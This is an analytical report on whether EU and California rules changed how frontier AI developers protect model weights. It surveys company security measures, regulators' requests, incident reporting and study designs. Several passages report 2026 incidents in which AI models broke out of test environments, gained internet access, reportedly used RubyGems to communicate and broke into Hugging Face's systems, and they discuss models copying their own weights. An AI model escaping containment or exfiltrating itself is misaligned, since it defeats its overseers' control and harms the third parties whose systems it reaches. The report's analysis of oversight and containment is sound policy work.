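The Financial Times reported on OpenAI's tighter internal security on 8 July 2025, two days before the Commission published the final Code. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that, to protect the weights, OpenAI was keeping internal systems offline unless they had explicit approval to connect to the internet. The company had also introduced biometric access controls and limited staff to projects they were cleared for. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) added that the company was vetting staff more thoroughly.

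These steps resemble the measures in Appendix 4 of the Code, and the EU had been publishing drafts for months, so OpenAI could have been complying early. But the people who spoke to the Financial Times attributed the steps to fear of espionage by Chinese rivals. OpenAI had started the work in 2024 and accelerated it after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI said that it was investing in security "as we seek to lead the industry" and denied that it was responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

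OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A rival can do this through an ordinary account, without the weights, so keeping internal systems offline would not have prevented it. OpenAI may therefore have taken the DeepSeek case as a sign that it was a target, and tightened its defences against all kinds of theft.

The controls that the two companies announced in 2026 also overlap with the Code:

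| Subject | Anthropic, from April 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 | Nearest requirement in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Fewer people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights | Fewer standing privileges in research systems | A check at least every six months on who and what can reach the weights |
| Outgoing traffic | Computing clusters block it by default | Riskier workloads have no direct route to the internet | Hardened interfaces, for instance with a cap on how fast data can leave |
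| Encryption of weights | Not mentioned | Stronger, without detail | At least 256-bit security, with keys on a dedicated chip |
| Isolation | Tighter isolated environments for workloads | Stronger sandboxes for untrusted code | Sandboxes from which a model cannot copy out its weights |
| Confidential computing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Trusted execution environments, where appropriate |

Standing access is permission that a person or program holds all the time, rather than for one task. Reducing it gives a thief fewer accounts worth stealing. Anthropic's default block on outgoing traffic, which lets data leave only by routes the company has allowed, is also stricter than the limits on transfer speed it introduced in May 2025.

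Confidential computing is a good place to look for an effect of the law, because the Code requires signatories to use it where appropriate and the companies were not using it widely. OpenAI had supported the idea before the Code existed, writing in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* that the technology showed promise for protecting weights but still needed research and investment. Neither company mentioned it when describing its new controls in August 2026. Developers may have made progress without announcing it, but the public record does not show that the Code accelerated adoption.

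OpenAI took its strongest explicit step on weights on 7 August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models. The night before, it had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said it had restarted a large training run on 28 August under the new requirements.

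By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described research systems in which network controls cut an entire training cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out so that the company can find weaknesses.

But the 2025 reports had already described OpenAI's internal systems as offline by default. OpenAI acknowledged that in July 2026 its models still exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. Either the earlier rule did not cover the research systems involved or it did not work well enough. Announcing a control is therefore poor evidence of how much of a company's infrastructure it covers.

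OpenAI's staff had also complained about internal security. Five people told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects. Three said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes. OpenAI replied that it now reviews them regularly and that its shared code repository does not contain the weights. The complaints therefore concern research ideas and software more directly than weights, although a flaw in the software could let an attacker in.

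### Theft, incidents and other pressures

The reasons that companies gave for the main steps are consistent:

| Date | Step | Stated reason | Legal duty named |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI hires Stuckey | High standards of security and compliance | None reported |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's tighter access rules become public | Leading the industry; staff cited Chinese rivals | None reported |
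| February 2026 | OpenAI fills its preparedness post | More powerful models | None reported |
| April 2026 | Anthropic starts its security drive | A model that attackers would want; more AI agents; fast-growing infrastructure | None |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI strengthens controls, including on weights | Astra's possible Critical rating | None |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI reports stronger isolation and monitoring | The July incident and Astra | None |
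| After July 2026 | OpenAI's "code red" sprint | Attackers with capable AI | None |

The incidents of 2026 are the clearest trigger for the August measures. In July, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards gained internet access and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in which its own models had accessed outside systems because of a configuration error in an outside tester's environment. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on the website of US Rep. Lieu's office.

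In these incidents the companies failed to contain their models, but nobody reported a theft of weights. Containment also helps protect weights, because a network that stops an agent from reaching outside systems makes it harder for anyone to move weights out. An agent that can leave its sandbox might also copy its own weights. In the same August post, Anthropic listed weight theft, models breaking out of its systems and attackers using AI to break in as risks its security now had to address together.

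OpenAI's own account supports the view that the incidents were a cause. Immediately afterwards, the company paused model use in research clusters where the work could run code or reach the internet, and it restored each workload only after checking it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the incident had added urgency to OpenAI's security work and shown that the company had underestimated its models' cyber abilities.

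Anthropic's case is different because most of its measures came before July. Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed to the incidents it reported. The explanation it gave for April, that a more capable model was a more attractive target, fits its case better.

Theft was a concern for every leading developer. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In September, US security agencies warned that six China-based firms were distilling American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In October, US authorities announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. None of these cases involved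 a reported theft of weights, but they give companies reasons to spend more on every kind of protection.

Investors are another source of pressure. In October 2026, Anthropic warned potential shareholders that states or insiders could gain access to its proprietary data, including information about its models, and that someone might use a false identity to get a job there, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company expected to be worth more than $1 trillion has a strong commercial reason to protect its models from theft.

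The same commercial pressure can also hold security back. Several people told Reuters that OpenAI's leaders had seemed more concerned with keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than with security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote of AI leaders that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure". OpenAI disputes this and says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

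### What the law may have added

A legal duty can influence a company that never mentions it. Security teams compete with product and research teams for engineers, and they can use the possibility of a fine to argue for more staff even when there has been no recent scare. These discussions would happen in budget meetings, and a company would be unlikely to report them in a public post about an incident. A developer also has a reason to keep quiet, because saying that it restricted access to weights in order to comply would imply that it had not complied before.

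However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all cited legal requirements when explaining a document or a change to one. Anthropic's plan for complying with SB 53 also covered how the company would respond to a safety incident, Bloomberg Government reported. When the three companies explained new controls, they cited capable models, attackers and incidents. This is some evidence that the law affected documents more than controls, though fear of admitting earlier breaches could explain part of the difference.

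The timing of OpenAI's changes is also evidence against a strong effect. Article 55 had applied for eleven months when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, and staff had been raising security concerns since before late 2022. Before the incident, OpenAI did not monitor all the training runs and other work in which models used tools. If the duty had made it much easier for the security team to get resources, OpenAI would probably have made its large reassignment of engineers sooner.

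The possibility of fines might explain the delay. The Commission's power to impose them began on 2 August 2026, five days before OpenAI announced stricter controls on weights. But OpenAI tied those controls to a test result from the previous few days and focused on the runs and models it considered most dangerous. A company worried mainly about fines would have had more reason to work through Appendix 4 for every model the Act covers. The prospect of fines may still have made managers more willing to approve measures that the incident had made urgent.

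Voluntary commitments can also help a security team get staff. Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that many of its goals, which include preventing the theft of its models, would need large efforts across many departments, and that it hoped making the goals public would help coordinate this work. A manager could cite such a goal when asking for engineers, much as a manager elsewhere might cite Article 55, though Anthropic can change its own goals more easily than it can change the law.

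The law could matter more once an emergency has passed. Anthropic always intended its engineers to return to their earlier work after the sprint, but Commitment 6 applies until a signatory publishes or deletes the weights. If developers keep larger security teams and tighter access rules after the scares of 2026 fade, the case for a legal effect will be stronger than it was in August, when the companies had several other reasons to act.

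## What regulators have collected, and what they will collect

Developers rarely credit the law when they publicly explain new security controls. They may be franker with regulators when the law requires them to answer, and both laws have begun to produce records of what developers tell regulators. Most of these records are confidential, so outsiders know a good deal about what regulators ask but little about how developers answer.

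### The first requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model. The AI Office first used this power on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he is well placed to know. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had acted that week.

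Mätzler writes that the AI Office's approach was very cooperative until that month. So during the first year of the European duty, a developer that did little to protect its weights faced conversations with the Office rather than formal demands. Any effect of the law in that year must have come from those conversations, preparation for the enforcement date, or companies' wish to comply.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the security requests were meant to establish whether developers had good cybersecurity for their models and good physical protection for the infrastructure. She said the main issue was how developers stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model. The requests also covered how much access developers gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored use of a model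 after release.

Mondaq sorts the threats in these requests into physical, human and AI-related risks. The Code has measures against all three, but a company that never signed it has to answer the same kind of question without having promised any of those measures. Its reply may be its first written account to a regulator of how it protects its weights.

Reports differ on how many companies received requests. Euractiv and Mondaq say that more than 30 received the copyright requests alone, which would put the total at about 40. But TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying in October that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received the security questions and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. The German news agency dpa (2026) also reported that the Commission had confirmed requests to more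 than 30 companies, covering both subjects.

"More than 30" is therefore best read as the total, of which only about 10 were asked about security. The figures are rounded. The two groups may overlap, because Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received questions on Article 55 as well as the other questions.

Virkkunen would not identify the recipients in August. In October she told dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* also names Google and reports that the Commission had asked all the large developers. That seems to conflict with Virkkunen's August statement that some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. The Commission has not published a list, so it is unclear whether Meta, xAI or Mistral AI had to answer the security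 questions.

Including Chinese firms matters for weight security because none of them signed the Code, so the law could add more protection at those firms than at Anthropic or OpenAI. There is no public record of how they replied.

A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. According to dpa, the higher of the two amounts applies, and the ceiling is the same for inadequate safeguards. Euractiv reported that the Commission would have to send a second request before fining a company that did not reply. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, while California's ceiling is $1 million per violation.

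### What has followed in Brussels

The Commission soon took a firmer tone in public. On 14 September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, quoted a spokesperson saying it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself, and was discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic.

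In mid-October Euronews reported that both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, and that the Office had judged these insufficient before it sent its requests. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not independently verified it. If accurate, the report is the only public sign of how a regulator rated what these developers submitted. The documents concerned the summer's incidents, in which models got out of test environments, so the judgement does not show that either company guards its weights badly.

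Virkkunen gave more detail on 9 October in remarks to the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise on enforcing the Act. The first topic of the requests was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The law may not reach that far, though. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing before release. This matters for weights because a developer's most valuable model is often unreleased. If the exemption is read broadly, Article 55 might not cover the theft of such a model at all, although the Code covers it for signatories. The Commission's questions about test environments suggest that it reads the exemption more narrowly. Stegmüller reported the same dispute in *Hugging-Face-Hack* on 15 October and wrote that the Commission had so far found no breach.

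The Scientific Panel met again on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Its members have signed confidentiality declarations, so the public is unlikely to learn from their meetings what developers submitted. By early December the Commission had not announced any fine or finding against a developer over security.

This is not surprising after a little more than three months. Requests for information come before formal proceedings, and the AI Office is small for the task. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The same staff are responsible for evaluating models and handling incidents, and assessing the defences of about 10 companies against professional spies requires rare skills. The Office can call on the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which supports the Commission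 department that the Office belongs to.

According to Mätzler, the Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower tool is the most promising for weight security, because customers can tell when a developer's documentation is poor but rarely know who can access the weights.

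### Incidents reported in Europe

The AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. In July 2026, OpenAI notified the Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

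In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not submitted a formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a platform for software developers that OpenAI's models reportedly used to communicate before the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article noted that the Act is not entirely clear on how serious an incident has to be before the reporting duty applies.

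The Act's general definition of a serious incident covers consequences such as death, serious harm to property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. Secretly copying a file of weights causes none of these at the time. The Code closes most of this gap by expressly making theft of weights reportable. But only signatories have accepted its wording, so Meta and the Chinese developers could argue that they need not report a theft without visible harm.

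These notifications are evidence that the law changed what developers tell regulators. OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face incident publicly, so the public would have learned of it without the Act. The duty probably helped mainly by giving the AI Office a formal role from the start and a basis for further questions.

### California's first year

In January 2026, California began requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers usually have 15 days to report, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could cover the risk that a model copies its own weights, but the statute exempts them from public records requests.

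The state has not said how many incident reports it has received. There may be very few, because the threshold is high, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered recommendations on how to extend the definition to loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", as quoted in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026). His order suggests that the existing definition does not clearly cover that attack.

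No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 is publicly known either. The most prominent allegation dates from February 2026, when the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated that model as High in cyber capability. The group said OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI disputed this and said the wording of its framework was ambiguous.

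The allegation did not concern the protection of weights, and a similar complaint about weights would be harder to support. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with the document that OpenAI published alongside the model, but no comparable public document shows whether several people really approve each request for access to OpenAI's weights. An outside group could complain if a security section were missing, but false claims in that section would probably be discovered only through an employee, an intruder or an investigation.

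The fullest study of how California is putting SB 53 into practice is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November. It explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* presents this as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave the public exposed.

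Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the report, now works at Anthropic, and another contributor, Michael Chen, has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Their close ties to the institutions involved give them a good view of the problems and give the report's criticism of the present arrangements some weight.

The report's criticism is that California "will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats basic matters as undecided, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive.

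For weight security, the level of detail matters most, because officials cannot verify a vague description. California has so far had published frameworks but little verification of them. SB 53 does not require independent audits, and officials learn from an incident report only about one failure after it happened, not about the defences that held.

California may soon ask for more. On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) also lists wider incident reporting and a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model. Two laws Newsom had recently signed create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. None of these measures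 yet sets a minimum for weight security, but a baseline standard could include one. The recommendations responded to models that escaped from tests, so containment may get more attention than theft.

### The records still to come

Several more records should follow in 2027 and 2028:

| Record | Date | What it could show about weights | Who will see it | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
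| California's summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027, then yearly | Thefts that met the state's narrow definition | The public | Company names, single cases, trade secrets, details that help attackers |
| California's summary of whistleblower reports | From 1 January 2027, then yearly | Warnings from employees, possibly including thefts that caused only financial loss | The public | Company names, single cases, sensitive details |
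| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | How developers describe their protections; reported incidents | The public for frameworks, the state for incident reports | Trade secrets and security details |
| Illinois's duty to protect weights | January 2027 | Whether a third state's rules lead developers to change their protections or only their documents | State officials first | Probably security details |
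| Illinois's independent audits | 2028 | An outsider's judgement of a developer's compliance | The developer, its auditor and the state; the public perhaps in part | Probably most technical findings |
| A Commission evaluation of a model | Possible since August 2026; no date set | Possibly the defences themselves | The Commission and its appointed experts | Confidential information |

California's first summary has no fixed publication date. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported only that the Office of Emergency Services would begin annual reports of anonymised, aggregated incidents in 2027. Because so few companies are covered, even a table of incidents by type might identify one of them, which gives officials a reason to publish very little detail. A summary could omit a figure for weight theft because no theft occurred, because none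 met the definition, or because officials had merged thefts into a larger category.

The summary of whistleblower reports may be more useful, because the Attorney General compiles it separately, using the Labor Code's wider definition of an incident. An employee might also report poor access controls before anyone exploits them. But the public will not learn which company a report concerned, and so will not be able to match it with a framework.

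New York's RAISE Act will mostly give another regulator documents that already exist, at least at first. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 inspired the laws in both New York and Illinois, and a company with a Californian framework can probably reuse much of it. When the act was signed in December 2025, the governor's office said that developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, much sooner than California usually requires. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have a supervisory role, and it could learn things that the frameworks leave out if it asks detailed questions about security.

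Illinois could add more evidence once its duty to protect weights begins in January 2027. Independent audits start a year later and could be the first regular outside check that an American state requires of frontier developers. Auditors can find out whether the controls work by sampling access logs or hiring people to attempt a theft, but if they just check whether a company followed its own framework, they may confirm only that it kept a vague promise.

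The audits also begin too late to give a clean baseline. By 2028 the European duty will be more than two years old, and the companies will have gone through the security drives of 2026. An audit could still help date the controls it examined, since change records and purchase orders show when a company introduced them. But auditors may not publish those dates, and developers will have good security reasons to resist publication.

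A Commission evaluation could go further than any of these. Under Article 92, the AI Office may itself evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient. The rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover access to models, the choice of independent experts, proceedings that may end in a fine, and the protection of confidential information. A draft of the rules would have let the Commission inspect source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

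A public authority that inspected the hosting infrastructure could examine a developer's defences directly instead of relying on a description of them. The Commission might not use its powers this way, because most evaluations of AI models test what a model can do. If officials held a copy of the weights for inspection, they would have to guard it as well as the developer does, or they would create an easier target. Inspecting the weights on the developer's own machines would avoid this problem.

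Outsiders would learn little about the details. According to Mondaq, the AI Office is likely to publicise enforcement measures against specific providers in some cases, and a published decision that a developer's security was inadequate would be strong evidence that the duty had force. If the Commission instead closes a case quietly after the company improves its controls, the law will have worked but there will be no public evidence of it.

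### Why few reported thefts would prove little

A low number of reported thefts would be weak evidence that weights are well protected, even if every developer reported in good faith. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. Noticing depends on the same logging and monitoring that the laws are meant to encourage. A developer with poor security could therefore report nothing, while one that had improved its monitoring could find an old intrusion and report it. A rise in reports after 2026 might mean that monitoring had improved.

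The definitions lower the count further, because developers often don't have to report a theft that hurts nobody. They may also not have to report an AI system that copies its own weights to another machine and does nothing harmful there.

There are also too few companies for theft reports to show quickly whether a law has reduced the risk. Suppose none of the roughly 10 companies that the Commission questioned about security suffers a theft in a year. If each company faced the same independent risk, that result would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an annual risk of theft of up to about 26 per cent per company. If developers detected and reported only half of all thefts, a year with no reports would be compatible with a risk of up to about 52 per cent. A law could halve the real risk without producing a visible difference in the reports for many years.

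There is no good count of weight thefts from before the laws to compare with later reports. Few developers had any duty to report a theft before August 2025, and a company that discovered one had strong commercial reasons to keep quiet. A first report in 2027 could therefore reflect the new duty to disclose rather than a rise in theft.

A single confirmed theft would still be useful evidence if regulators recorded how it happened. An intrusion by a criminal group using a stolen password would suggest that the developer had fallen short of even modest security. A leading state cyber agency might succeed even against a developer that met every requirement of the Code, since signatories need not plan for state attackers they do not expect. California's anonymised summaries are unlikely to include this information. The European reports may, but only the AI Office will see them in full.

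## Comparisons that could isolate the effect of the law

Outsiders will learn little from counts of stolen weights for years, so any estimate of the laws' effect must be based on what developers write and do. A law caused a change only if the developer would have acted differently without it, and nobody can observe OpenAI or Meta in a world without Article 55. Researchers need a substitute for that missing case, such as the same company a year earlier, a company the law does not bind, or an asset it does not mention. Every available substitute differs from the missing case in ways unrelated to the law.

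### Six explanations and their predictions

A developer that protects its weights better in 2026 than in 2024 may be responding to a legal duty, its own published policy, customers and competitors, fear of theft, an incident, or government pressure outside the two laws. The cause should affect which companies change, when they change and how they describe it.

| Explanation | Who would change | When | In what words |
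|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Every developer the law binds, especially those that had done least | Near the dates when duties or fines began, or near the drafts | Terms and numbers from the law, often in documents for regulators |
| Own voluntary policy | Developers whose models reach a capability named in their framework | When tests show the capability | Capability levels and test results |
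| Customers and competitors | Companies that sell to businesses, or that are raising money | Before large contracts, share sales or rival launches | Certifications, audits, leading the industry |
| Fear of theft | Companies with the most valuable unreleased models | After a known theft or a warning of espionage | Attackers and trade secrets of every kind |
| Incidents | The company involved, then others with similar systems | Within days or weeks | The failure and its repair |
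| Other government pressure | Companies under investigation or dependent on government contracts | After an official warning or inquiry | National security, cooperation with agencies |

Several of these predictions coincided in the summer of 2026. Within about a month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Commission gained the power to impose fines, and OpenAI found that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, so any new control at OpenAI that August fits three rows of the table. The timing of a new control is more informative at a company where only one of these things happened. Mistral AI may be such a company, but it gives its Security Goal to the AI Office, not to the public.

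Causes can also overlap. If the Hugging Face incident and the prospect of a fine would each have been enough to make OpenAI restrict access to its weights, it would have done so without the law. A perfect comparison would then put the law's effect at zero, even if OpenAI's managers had worried about fines. Alternatively, the prospect of a fine may persuade managers only after an incident has made the danger real to them. In that case, a study of companies without incidents would miss the law's contribution.

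### Before and after

The simplest design compares a developer's conduct before and after a duty takes effect. Zhu compared how open companies were about framework revisions before and after 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. SB 53 requires a justification for each material modification, so one might expect companies to leave fewer changes unexplained after that date.

| | Later version published before 2026 | Later version published in 2026 |
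|---|---|---|
| Revisions with a company account | 3 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | 5 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver) |
| Material changes | 153 | 239 |
| Silent on the strict reading | 92 (60%) | 160 (67%) |
| Silent on the lenient reading | 35 (23%) | 83 (35%) |

On the strict reading, silence rose by about 7 percentage points. The usual way to express the uncertainty is to compute a standard error from the two shares and the number of changes behind each:

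√(0.601 × 0.399 / 153 + 0.669 × 0.331 / 239) ≈ 0.050

The 95 per cent interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 3 points lower to 17 points higher, so the data are compatible with a small improvement after SB 53 or a substantial deterioration.

Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the 392 changes as independent when they come from only eight revisions. One person or team writes each changelog, and a decision to keep it short can leave dozens of changes out at once.

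An exact test accounts for this. If the date made no difference, any three of the eight revisions could equally well have been the early ones, which gives 56 possible groupings. In 11 of them, the later group is more silent than the early group by at least the observed gap, so the p-value is about 0.20. Counting gaps of that size in either direction raises the total to 21 of 56, or about 0.38, so chance could easily have produced the result.

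The test also cannot give a p-value below 1/56, or about 0.018, however extreme the data. Only the two most extreme arrangements could fall below the conventional 5 per cent threshold, so a real but moderate effect would usually go undetected.

On the lenient reading, silence rose by 12 points. In the exact test, a rise at least that large appears in 10 of the 56 arrangements, so this rise is hardly firmer than the other. The simple interval, from about 3 to 21 points, excludes zero, so relying on it alone could mislead readers into concluding that companies had become less open since SB 53.

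The strict gap also depends on the cutoff date. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 counts as "before", although it appeared on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after Article 55 began to apply. Moving the cutoff to 2 August 2025 reclassifies only that revision and widens the gap from 7 points to 12. Only Anthropic and DeepMind have revisions on both sides of Zhu's cutoff. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56 to 67 per cent, while DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48.

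The calculation also leaves out five Anthropic revisions, four of them from 2026, that have full marked-up copies. Zhu gives these a silent rate of zero because a marked-up copy shows every change. With every revision weighted equally, the average silent rate falls from 47 per cent before 2026 to 38 per cent from 2026 on if the five are included, and rises from 63 to 68 per cent if they are not. Neither version is clearly right, since the marked-up revisions come from one company and two other early revisions remain uncoded. Because the direction of the change depends on whether the five are included, the result cannot support a claim about the law, and Zhu makes no causal claim.

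None of this measures security, since the figures show only whether companies explained their revisions. Anticipatory compliance also blurs the starting line.

Records of practice would allow a much better before-and-after study. If a developer had counted each month since early 2024 how many people and programs could access its weights, a researcher could see whether the number dropped near a legal date or was already falling. Developers could probably reconstruct these counts from access logs, but none has published them.

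### Signatories and refusers

The Code is voluntary, so companies that refused it offer a natural comparison with those that signed. Of those that refused, only Meta has published more than one version of its framework. Zhu's counts allow a rough comparison of Meta with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the signatories that have revised their frameworks and explained the revision since August 2025. On the strict reading, 113 of these signatories' 166 material changes were silent (68 per cent), compared with 54 of Meta's 81 (67 per cent).

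The two groups differ more in what they added. New commitments made up 70 per cent of Meta's material changes and 32 per cent of the signatories'. Meta's earlier version already contained 49 commitments, compared with 40 in Microsoft's and 33 in the DeepMind version of February 2025, so Meta was not starting from an unusually short document. On this evidence, signing the Code did not make companies more open about revisions or more willing to add commitments.

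Comparing Meta with Anthropic can at best show the effect of signing. It provides very little evidence about the law as a whole, because neither Article 55 nor SB 53 depends on signing. If Meta matches the signatories, one possible reason is that Article 55 affects both groups equally.

Companies also chose whether to sign the Code. Meta had based its AI strategy on weights that anyone could download, so it had less to protect and more reason to resist rules on protecting it. A company that already met most of the Code's requirements could sign without changing much. The signatories might therefore have had better security than the non-signatories even without the Code.

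The standard remedy is to compare how much the two groups changed instead of their levels, after checking that both were following parallel trends before August 2025. Meta's framework has no revision from before that date that could show such a trend. The Chinese refusers provide even less evidence, because they have published no comparable series of frameworks. Their replies to the Commission's security questions would help, particularly if they included the date each protection began.

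### Inside and outside California's thresholds

SB 53's duties on weights apply to developers above two thresholds, 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. Companies just above and just below a threshold should be similar in most other ways, so if those just above it had markedly better security, that would be good evidence that the law caused the difference.

In practice, outsiders cannot tell which companies SB 53 covers. CSIS counted models above the computing threshold from only xAI and OpenAI, but Anthropic has published a compliance framework under the law and evidently considers itself covered.

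The frameworks show no obvious break at the threshold either. Amazon, Cohere, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 each published one labelled version in February 2025 and had not published a second when Zhu assembled the documents. Cohere's inaction could be consistent with the law if the company is too small for the duty to apply, but Amazon's revenue is far above the statutory minimum. Naver, which has no model on CSIS's list of those above the threshold, published a full revision in July 2026.

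A deeper flaw in the computing threshold is that a developer crosses it by training a larger model, which is usually more capable and more attractive to thieves. Any security improvement that follows could therefore come from the law, the developer's own capability rules or fear of theft. A company below the threshold may also fall under Article 55, whose obligations are presumed to apply from a tenth as much computation.

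The revenue threshold is more promising. A developer that earns $450 million one year and $550 million the next becomes subject to the duties on 1 January without any sudden change in its models. A researcher could compare its access controls before and after that date. But such a company would also be growing quickly, which changes security regardless of the law because more staff need access and there is more money to spend on protection. There may also be only one or two such companies in any year.

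### Matching text to the statute

When a company's document repeats a law's phrases, it is reasonable to conclude that the law shaped the document. Zhu found that the section on updates in Anthropic's compliance framework follows SB 53 almost word for word, then adds a changelog, which the statute does not require. xAI's adoption of the Code's "Security Goal" is similar evidence for Europe.

The Code's influence is easiest to detect in details that a company would be unlikely to choose independently. Any security department might decide to encrypt its weights. But if several companies that had no fixed schedule before 2025 all began to review access rights every six months, the Code would be the likely reason. The same applies to its five-day deadline for reporting a serious breach. OpenAI's public framework follows the subjects in Appendix 4 but leaves out most of these numbers, so outsiders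 cannot apply this test where it would be most useful.

A careful study would compare a company's framework with its earlier versions, the successive drafts of the Code, and the frameworks of rival companies. A phrase that appears in a company's document before it appears in any draft cannot have come from the Code, and the Code may have taken it from the company. A sentence shared by two developers may come from a common adviser or from copying, as the overlap between xAI and OpenAI suggests.

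Comparing a company's wording with the Code's can show why the company wrote something, but not whether it changed its systems. The comparison also misses a company that followed the whole Code but described its measures in its own words. Regulators could extend the test to practice by checking when measures began. If a developer's first device register and first six-monthly access review both dated from August 2025, the match would be much harder to dismiss as lawyers' drafting.

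### Asking companies why they acted

Companies have said the law led them to change documents, but they have attributed new security controls to more capable models, attackers and incidents. Taken at face value, these explanations suggest that the laws changed companies' documents more than how they protect their model weights.

However, companies gave no public reason for 206 (43 per cent) of the 480 material changes in the twelve revisions that Zhu traced. In 118 of these cases, the company's account of its changes did not mention the relevant kind of commitment. The other 88 changes were made by xAI, which published no account. The 206 include 12 of the 34 changes to security commitments.

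The reasons companies do give are unlikely to be a fair sample. Companies fully identify strengthened commitments more often than weakened ones, so a list of stated reasons would over-represent improvements. A company also gains more from saying it acted out of responsibility than from saying it acted to avoid a fine.

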